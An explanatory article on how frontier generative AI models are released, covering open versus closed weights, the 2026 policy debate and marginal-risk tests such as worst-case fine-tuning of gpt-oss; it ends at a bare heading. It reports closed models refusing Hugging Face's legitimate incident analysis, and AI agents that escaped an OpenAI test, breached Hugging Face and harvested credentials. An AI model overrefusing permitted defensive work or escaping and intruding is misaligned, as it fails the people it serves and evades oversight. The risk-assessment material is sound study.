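# Transparent and inclusive release of frontier generative AI models

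## What an AI release consists of and what openness asks of it

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, software or other material on request. An organisation that builds one can keep it in-house, sell access to it, or let anyone download a copy. Release means making a model, or parts of it, available to anyone outside the developer. The decision to release matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because the abilities that help a programmer or a biologist can also help someone who intends harm.

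A developer releasing an AI model decides which parts to publish, who may use them, and what to tell the public about how it built and tested the model. People usually describe these separate decisions as a single choice between "open" and "closed".

### What a developer can release

A developer produces or sets up the parts of a release in roughly this order:

- Training data, the material from which the model learns. For a large language model this now runs to tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text. A developer can publish the data or only a description of them.
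- Training code, the programs that feed the data through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the data well.
- Weights, which are those numbers once training has ended.
- Code to run the model, which loads the weights and turns a request into an answer. Weights are useless without it.
- Evaluation results, meaning scores on tests of ability and safety.
- Documentation, such as a technical report on design and training, or a system card, which covers a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards against misuse.
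- Hosted access, the use of the model on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. The user sends requests and receives answers, and the weights stay where they are.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the parts of an AI release into three groups: access to the model itself, parts that help outsiders analyse its risks (training data, evaluation results, documentation), and parts that help them replicate it (training code, configuration settings, training logs). The groups overlap because replicating a model also requires its training data. Developers may withhold data because of concerns about privacy, consent and intellectual property, while competition and fear of misuse are stronger reasons to withhold code.

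Few developers release nearly as much material with their models as the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six language models published in November 2026. The nearly complete release includes the final weights, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at successive points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. For the later stages of training, it also includes programs that others can use to regenerate the data.

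### Three demands that share one word

People who ask for openness in AI may want transparency, access or inclusiveness. Transparency means information about what went into a model, how well it works, where it fails, and what the developer did about the risks. Access is the ability to use, study and modify the model. Inclusiveness concerns who gets the information and access in practice, and who has a say in what the model becomes. A release can do well on one of these and badly on another.

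Anyone can download the weights of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models, but the company discloses little about their training data. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), gives the number of layers, the learning rates and two techniques that kept training stable. The report describes the training data, more than 32 trillion tokens, in two paragraphs that list "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories" without naming a source. Models like these are open-weight. To be open-source under the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, they would also need to come with code and detailed information about the data.

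Like DeepSeek, other developers of open-weight models tend to disclose little about pretraining, the long first stage of training. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosure about this stage. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model met three. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 on average, against 16.07 for the 14 releases whose developers also shared training code and data resources. Part of that gap arises because some of the criteria give credit for the same resources that were used to group the releases. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NVIDIA (2026) lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed" on the page where it offers the model. Someone who has the weights can measure what such a model does, but will find it much harder to learn whether the training data included the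 questions in a published test, which would inflate the model's score, or personal information that the model could repeat.

Other developers publish a system card for a model but keep its weights closed. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, an image generator that it ran on its own servers, and Anthropic did it in 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Researchers now cite the Claude card as a source on the model, as in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026). Readers of a card learn what the developer chose to report about capabilities, tests and risks, but they can't check it against the weights.

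A developer can also be transparent about some aspects of a model and not others. Xu and Mustafaraj, whose 2024 study Islam and Zaman cite, traced OpenAI's documents for successive GPT models and found that the descriptions of limitations and uses became clearer while information about development became more opaque. A closed model is sometimes better documented than an open-weight one. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, required each model's knowledge cutoff. Google had documented a cutoff of January 2025 for its closed Gemini 3.5 Flash, but LG had disclosed none for its open-weight K-EXAONE.

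Inclusiveness is harder to judge from the release alone because it depends so much on people outside the developer. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a component available from giving people access to it, which also requires resources, usability and utility. Kimi K3's weights, for example, are free to download, but they take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), and NVIDIA tested the model on eight of its GB300 data-centre processors. A chat website doesn't provide the weights, but it reaches people who have never written code. Solaiman noted that ChatGPT's conversational design let a wider range of people try the model, which also raised new concerns about misuse.

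Access to an open model does not necessarily give people a say in how it is made. For *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with people from several sectors on what responsible openness would look like. They argue that even when a system is open, its creators still decide what data it learns from, which values training instils and what uses they permit. Their example is DeepSeek, whose model users found does not talk about Tiananmen Square. A skilled team with the weights could try to train that behaviour away, but everyone else gets the model as DeepSeek made it. The participants did not agree on a remedy, or even on whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something else.

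### Solaiman's six levels of access

Solaiman's framework deals mainly with access. She built it from generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022, and placed each according to its original release.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What an outsider cannot do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read announcements and look at selected samples, if there are any | Run, test or study the model | Everything, including whether the public knows the model exists |
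| Gradual or staged | Use the versions or functions opened so far | Use what the developer is still holding back | The timing of the next step and all unpublished parts |
| Hosted | Enter requests on a website or in an app and read the answers | Do anything the interface does not offer; see the weights | Accounts, filters, records of use, changes to the model, withdrawal of service |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software; sometimes fine-tune the model | See the weights or keep a copy | The same, plus limits on the volume of requests and on the functions available |
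| Downloadable | Run, inspect, modify and keep the model, given the hardware | Examine or reuse whatever parts the developer withheld | The withheld parts and the terms of the licence |
| Fully open | All of this, and also study the data and retrain the model, given the computing power | Nothing that depends on a withheld part | The terms of the licence |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour.

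Researchers can learn much more about a model through an API than through a hosted website. A website mostly allows simple probing, one request at a time. Through an API, a researcher can run thousands of test questions automatically and sometimes learn things the developer never published. For example, EleutherAI, a research collective, used its testing software on OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models. Outsiders cannot query a fully closed model at all. Solaiman points out that developers can choose flattering samples, such as pictures with only animals or human silhouettes, and outsiders learn little from these about how an image generator depicts people.

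*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that "open-source" AI generally refers both to fully open models and to those that anyone may download but that have some parts missing, and that the benefits and risks depend on exactly which parts are available. Solaiman classed OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, as downloadable because outsiders could not easily find the exact datasets used to train it. Her fully open examples include BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in over 30 working groups. BLOOM is one of the few models that many people outside a single company helped build.

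The levels are less strictly ordered than the table suggests. In a staged release, a developer moves a model through the other levels, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Kimi K3 moved along the gradient within a month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a hosted service and an API, with the weights to follow by 27 July, and the company released them by then. A developer can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to people it has approved, which Solaiman calls gating.

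In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, Solaiman told policymakers that no point on the gradient is the safest. People can misuse a fully open model, but a closed one gets less scrutiny, and outside researchers need access to models to study safety. She mentioned work at the University of Maryland on watermarking, which marks AI output so that others can recognise it. The researchers tested their method on Meta's OPT.

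### What the developer keeps, and what it gives up for good

The sharpest break on the gradient is between API access and downloadable weights. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, every request passes through them. The developer can require accounts, filter requests and answers, limit how much each user generates, monitor the records for suspicious patterns and ban the people responsible. If it finds a flaw, it can retrain the model and replace the old version for everyone at once. It can also shut the service down. These controls are imperfect, since some attacks require only the ability to send requests, but the developer can keep improving them.

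Publishing a model's weights permanently ends most of this control over that model. Users can run copies on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them. They can switch off a content filter, fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and share the result. The developer can correct the next version but can't recall the one it has released. Hugging Face stopped distributing GPT-4chan, a model that a user had fine-tuned on posts from one of the most toxic boards on the internet, but a platform can't remove copies that people have already saved.

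The remaining controls are mostly legal. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and share Kimi K3, but a business that sells access to language models and has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months must sign a separate agreement before using it commercially. Such a term has some force against a large company with customers and a public address, but very little against an anonymous user. Solaiman considers licences hard to enforce once a model is downloadable.

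A developer can also lose control of a model through a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023. A developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user passes the files to a colleague, so Solaiman regards gating as a barrier, but an unreliable one for downloadable models.

When developers give up control of a model by releasing its weights, users become more independent. The Korean survey study notes that researchers can keep one version of an open-weight model and rerun it indefinitely, whereas the owner of a hosted commercial model can change it over time. Users of open weights can also choose who runs the model for them. For *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on computational biology, researchers accessed Claude Opus 5 and the other closed models through their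 developers' own APIs, but accessed the open-weight GLM 5.2 through five different companies.

### The field at the end of 2026

The strongest models that the public can use are closed. Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in a comparison dated 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Fully open models come largely from universities and non-profit groups. The largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second on most coding and agent tests against four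 open-weight models of about the same date, and its main weakness is expert-level science. All these comparisons exclude unreleased models, and Raschka cautions that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

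## Arguments for and against publishing the weights of the strongest models

The debate over open weights is about models at or near the frontier, where publication gives outsiders the most and also puts the most capability beyond the developer's control. Almost nobody wants developers to publish every model, and few of the main participants want to ban open weights. The disagreement became a public fight in July 2026, just after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, while officials in Washington were discussing whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

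### The case for publication

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. In *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch, without OpenAI or Anthropic among them. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory companies and organisations.

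The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single provider. The signatories say open weights benefit safety too, because many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They want the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, support shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and ask for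 targeted legal remedies for unlawful distillation.

The signatories do not ask developers to publish their strongest models. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign the letter and keep theirs closed.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter with the comment that the world needs frontier models of both kinds. Three days earlier, in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he had said that American companies should be free to use Chinese models because they can customise them and run them in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. He thought a world that relied on one model, with "one single source of failure", would be much more vulnerable. He also wanted Anthropic to make Claude Mythos available to everyone. Anthropic offered the model, which had strong hacking abilities, only to selected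 users. Huang asked for it "as a service", meaning hosted access, and did not ask for its weights.

According to a press summary, *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, along with the idea of AI as a public good.

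### The case for restraint

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in a company statement three days after it appeared. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights.

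Open weights matter more to his second fear, which is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here than closed ones, because developers lose the controls they have over hosted models. He still opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

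Amodei would instead keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting less capable ones. In an essay the month before, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wrote that the release of frontier models that miss high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". Together, these proposals would leave most open-weight models alone and might give the government a veto over the strongest.

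The same test could be harder for an open-weight model to pass. The developer of a hosted model can count filters and account bans among its safeguards, while an open-weight model has to be safe after users have removed whatever safeguards they can. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open weights add risk, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, warns in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

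In mid-August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its models' cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. Other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identified it from his link as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Brockman urged other companies to repair their systems while they still had time, but did not ask Z.ai to hold the model back or governments to prohibit it.

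### What each party stands to gain

Nvidia sells the processors that run both open and closed models. Huang told Axios that "Free AI should be great for chips", and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that wider adoption could raise Nvidia's sales. The arrival of Kimi K3 had also contributed to a fall in chip shares, so Huang had to reassure investors. He has since left Nvidia. His departure could weaken the open models he championed and strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Financial Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

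Many of the other signatories rent out computing power, host open-weight models or build applications on them, and cheap models raise their sales or cut their costs. Hugging Face, which also signed, has built its business around open models.

OpenAI has interests on both sides. It publishes an open model but earns its money mainly from closed ones, and closed developers benefit when governments scrutinize open weights more closely. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that Chinese advances were no argument against openness and that the country needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter, because the text imposes no duty on it. Brockman's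 advice to defenders features OpenAI products, such as its coding agent Codex, although he adds that competitors' tools would also work.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Limits on distillation would stop rivals from using Claude's answers to build cheaper models, and chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He points to other proposals that go against the company's interests, such as testing frontier models more strictly than models that are catching up.

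In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the AI researcher Yoav Artzi suggests that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow, because people avoid complexities that do not serve their goals. The letter supports his view in one respect, since its signatories give the loss of control two sentences before arguing that a prohibition would be wrong.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

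The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face had been in that position two weeks earlier, when an AI agent broke into part of its systems through a malicious dataset and spent a weekend collecting passwords and other credentials. The company used AI agents to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

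Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its team first sent a log containing real attack commands and malicious code to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because of that content. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials within the company's systems.

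The disclosure did not name the models that had refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported from a later account by the company that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they turned down "a large part of that work". The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's models.

Advocates of openness quickly cited the incident in support of their position. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, concluded that the United States should not limit its models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face is more cautious in its written account. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready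 on their own infrastructure, but says the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defenders. It is weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job without being one of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

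Supporters of restraint can also offer defenders vetted access. Brockman tells security teams to apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme before they need it, so that they have a model approved for investigating attacks. Approval would prevent most refusals, but a team using a hosted model would still have to send its evidence to the provider. Academics who study attacks also find special access much harder to get than researchers who study defence, according to Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge who spoke to Hall for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

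Both sides can cite the intrusion. It began with closed models that had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests, which fits the signatories' warning that closed systems are not inherently safe. Brockman saw it as an early example of what an ordinary attacker will be able to do within months, as models of similar ability spread.

The case for publishing weights depends heavily on how fast defenders can repair weaknesses. In software, they can sometimes do so very quickly. Brockman asked a publicly available OpenAI model to inspect his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. A large company with old code and forgotten permissions will need far longer, which is why he fears the coming months. But he expects AI eventually to help defenders more than attackers, partly because it can write more secure code and prove mathematically that a program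 has certain security properties.

Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, mainly because of biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Developing, manufacturing and distributing vaccines or treatments would take years even in the best case, and giving more people access to the model would not shorten that by much. Amodei presents this asymmetry as a concern that needs testing, and he has not shown that any published model gives such help. But if he is right about biology, evidence from cybersecurity can't settle the question for AI as a whole.

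The signatories' comparison with open-source software has another weakness. Users of an open-source program have every reason to install a corrected version after a volunteer finds a flaw, but if a researcher finds a way to make a published model assist with attacks, an attacker has every reason to keep using the uncorrected version. Open weights therefore make safeguards harder to enforce, even though they help researchers invent them, as the signatories say.

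### Whether withholding a model matters if a rival publishes a similar one

Huang answered Anthropic's caution over Mythos by saying that "open models are available anyhow". Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly argues in Hall's article that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its reply to Amodei, finds his cybersecurity concerns credible but expects sophisticated actors to obtain advanced capabilities regardless of restrictions.

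Brockman accepts that the gap is only a few months and wants defenders to use it. If defenders get a model in spring and attackers get its equal in autumn, defenders have the summer to find and repair the flaws that the attackers' model would expose. The benefit depends on how much defenders get done in that time, so OpenAI's programme does little for a hospital that never applies or lacks the staff to act on what the model finds.

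A few months would help much less in Amodei's biological scenario, where a defence takes years. If one developer withholds a dangerous model and another publishes an equally capable one in the same year, the world is hardly safer. Amodei therefore wants tests to apply everywhere and says that China's government would have to agree. He thinks it might, because it has as much reason as anyone to fear biological weapons. He also expects limits on chips and distillation to widen the gap. His argument supports rules that bind all the leading developers more strongly than it supports restraint by a single company.

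Huang's argument can excuse a developer that publishes a model no better than those already available, but not one that publishes the strongest model yet, because no equivalent exists at that moment. Each developer could also point to a rival that it expects to publish next, which would leave nobody responsible for the result. Testers can measure how much a release adds beyond existing models.

Others think US restraint could make matters worse. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open-weight models are harder to keep safe, but argues that if American developers stopped releasing them, the world would rely on Chinese models that may be more dangerous. Hedlin wants the US government to pay for safer American open-weight models and share the safety methods with China. This could improve the models that ordinary businesses and researchers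 use. But malicious users can still choose the model with the weakest protection, so a safer American model would do little to stop them unless Chinese developers adopted the same methods.

### Whether irreversibility should decide the matter

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publication can't be undone. Waiting is therefore valuable when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, especially if testing is likely to provide an answer in the meantime. This is a strong reason for caution with a model that is more capable than any already public.

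OpenAI's experience supports the case against publishing weights. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Brockman wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. OpenAI made this mistake despite having the weights, expert staff and every opportunity to test. A company that made the same mistake about a model whose weights it had published could only warn people.

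Waiting to publish the weights also has drawbacks. Start-ups and researchers go without the model, and some losses may be hard to reverse, for example if companies build their products on a Chinese alternative and stay with it. There is always more to learn about a model, so a developer that waited for certainty would never publish. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay in AI Frontiers, objects that arguments for restricting frontier AI often rest on speculative projections. It proposes that regulators permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they could not reduce by less burdensome means. Regulators would weigh proven risks against the benefits and consider how much confidence the estimates deserve.

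The signatories of the July letter similarly want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That could work well for hosted models, since the developer can react when harm appears. With open weights, a rule made after a released model causes harm can only cover its successors. The standard makes more sense if dangerous results in pre-release tests count as a demonstration. On that reading, the signatories, who also call for rigorous evaluation, are close to Amodei's position.

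They would still disagree about what to do when test results are unclear. AI Frontiers' approach would let the developer publish, while the standard in Amodei's June essay would require the developer to show that the model was safe enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, a position close to Amodei's. It also surveyed current practice and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, so people on both sides can call for testing without agreeing on what counts as passing.

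### Whether closed models concentrate power or allow enforcement

Anthropic can ban a Claude user who plans an attack, but the same power lets it decide which researchers, companies and governments may use the model at all. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns that an institution controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the governor of the technology. He considers many leaders of the frontier companies thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system." Chatham House, a British policy institute, goes further and argues that only wider access to and use of AI can reduce the concentration of power.

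Governments can also use this control. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, and the models went offline for nearly three weeks. The government could do this because the models ran on Anthropic's servers. Customers who had done nothing wrong also lost service. If they had been using downloaded weights, they could have kept working, but so could anyone using the same weights to break into computers.

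In a post on X, Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate power but attributed this to the technology, above all to the advantage of having more computing power. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever has the most chips, roughly the frontier developers again and perhaps the hardware companies. He is right that free weights do not give anyone the means to train the next model, and a model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive even to run. His argument applies less to a customer's worry about being cut off, because a university that can't train a frontier model can still rent machines from several competing companies to run an open one, and none of those companies can withdraw the model permanently.

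Amodei's own remedy is regulation that constrains the largest companies. He compares fair institutions to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, and says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones. His example is California's SB 53, which he says exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. Critics such as Sacks see a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Exempting small companies partly answers this criticism, but Amodei wants strict tests to depend on a model's capability, so a small company that published a frontier model would presumably still face them. People worried about concentration most want to see competitors of this kind.

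## Measuring how much misuse risk a release adds

Tests of whether a model is safe to publish are more useful if they measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond the risk from existing models and tools. It isn't enough to ask whether the model could help a criminal, because a search engine can do that too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-point framework for estimating marginal risk.

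### From a named threat to a decision

An assessor starts by naming one threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad because it covers separate threats, such as finding software flaws and writing malware, which Kapoor and colleagues complain researchers often lump together. A lone hacker and a state agency should also be assessed separately, since a model that helps the hacker a great deal may add nothing to what the agency can do.

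The assessor then establishes how much harm already happens without the model and how well society copes with it, to avoid blaming the model for existing harm. People made fake sexual images of others in Photoshop long before image generators existed, and a single Telegram bot used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 of them. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding software flaws. Existing defences such as spam filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

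Next, the assessor tests the new model and compares it with what is already available or with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through an API. If the comparison is with an API, Kapoor and colleagues want the assessor to check how well its safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed release is safe.

People who have the weights can remove the safeguards, so how often the published version refuses harmful requests is a poor guide to what a determined misuser could do with it. In a serious assessment, testers estimate the upper limit of what a misuser could do by using a version that no longer refuses and that they have made as capable as they can in the dangerous subject.

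The assessor then considers how defences could adapt to the new risk, perhaps with help from the model itself, and writes down the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether the added risk is acceptable, because it doesn't weigh that risk against the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of withholding it. It also misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

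The researchers applied the framework to two threats. They found that open image generators added considerable risk of fake intimate images. Users could fine-tune the models to depict a specific person, other people could then use the result without expertise, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. There were already documented victims. For automated searches for software flaws, they found that the marginal risk was low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

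The second result depended on the researchers' stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions were reasonable in early 2024. Anyone repeating the analysis now would have to start by re-examining the last one, because models have gone from assisting with attacks to carrying out long stretches of them alone.

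Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, although this didn't make the studies wrong. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

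### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI made one of the more thorough attempts to measure this risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

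They compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats.

The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. In those tests, the biology version scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

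The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. In competition exercises where the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

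Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was publicly available but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study tested something close to what a capable misuser would have, which refusal scores don't measure. Its comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was also cautious. The team did not give those models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added.

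For the biology comparison with o3, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most that an attacker might get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards worked even moderately well, attackers did not have a tool that good. The result is therefore evidence that gpt-oss fell below OpenAI's danger threshold, but it does not show that misusers already had something equivalent. The comparison with other open-weight models is more relevant to that question, and gpt-oss was slightly ahead of them.

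METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met. The sixth was for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them.

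This omission matters because o3 was close to the threshold. It beat the expert baseline on every biology test but one, out of four. The remaining test, ProtocolQA, measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, and much depended on it. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores in an earlier version of that test, reran all the models and added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which o3 also scored below the experts. Outsiders can see these scores, but they can't tell how much higher a model would have to score before OpenAI declined to release it.

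METR's endorsement was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then published the improved version.

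### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Nearly a year later, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test.

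The company's own evaluations covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested whether the models could both recite and apply their knowledge. Testers also gave the models harmful requests, in some cases with access to tools. Another test set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The models' results on all of these tests were similar to those of other open-weight models.

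Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including some about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage its work or behave differently when it recognised a test. Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find Inkling's worst-case capabilities. From these tests, the company concluded that releasing Inkling would probably not make misuse materially more dangerous than other open-weight models had already made it.

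The assessment was broader than OpenAI's, which concentrated on two catastrophic threats. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still be more dangerous if it is cheaper to run or simpler to adapt. Wallace and colleagues said their test scores did not account for this.

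If the tests were sound, they showed that someone planning harm would gain little by choosing Inkling over other models that were already free to download. This supports the decision to publish, but it does not mean that Inkling is harmless. If those other models could seriously help with an attack, Inkling could offer the same help and still pass. The result also depends on when the company made the comparison. By mid-2026, the available open-weight models were far more capable than those OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss, so the same standard permitted a far more capable model.

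### Small increases against a rising baseline

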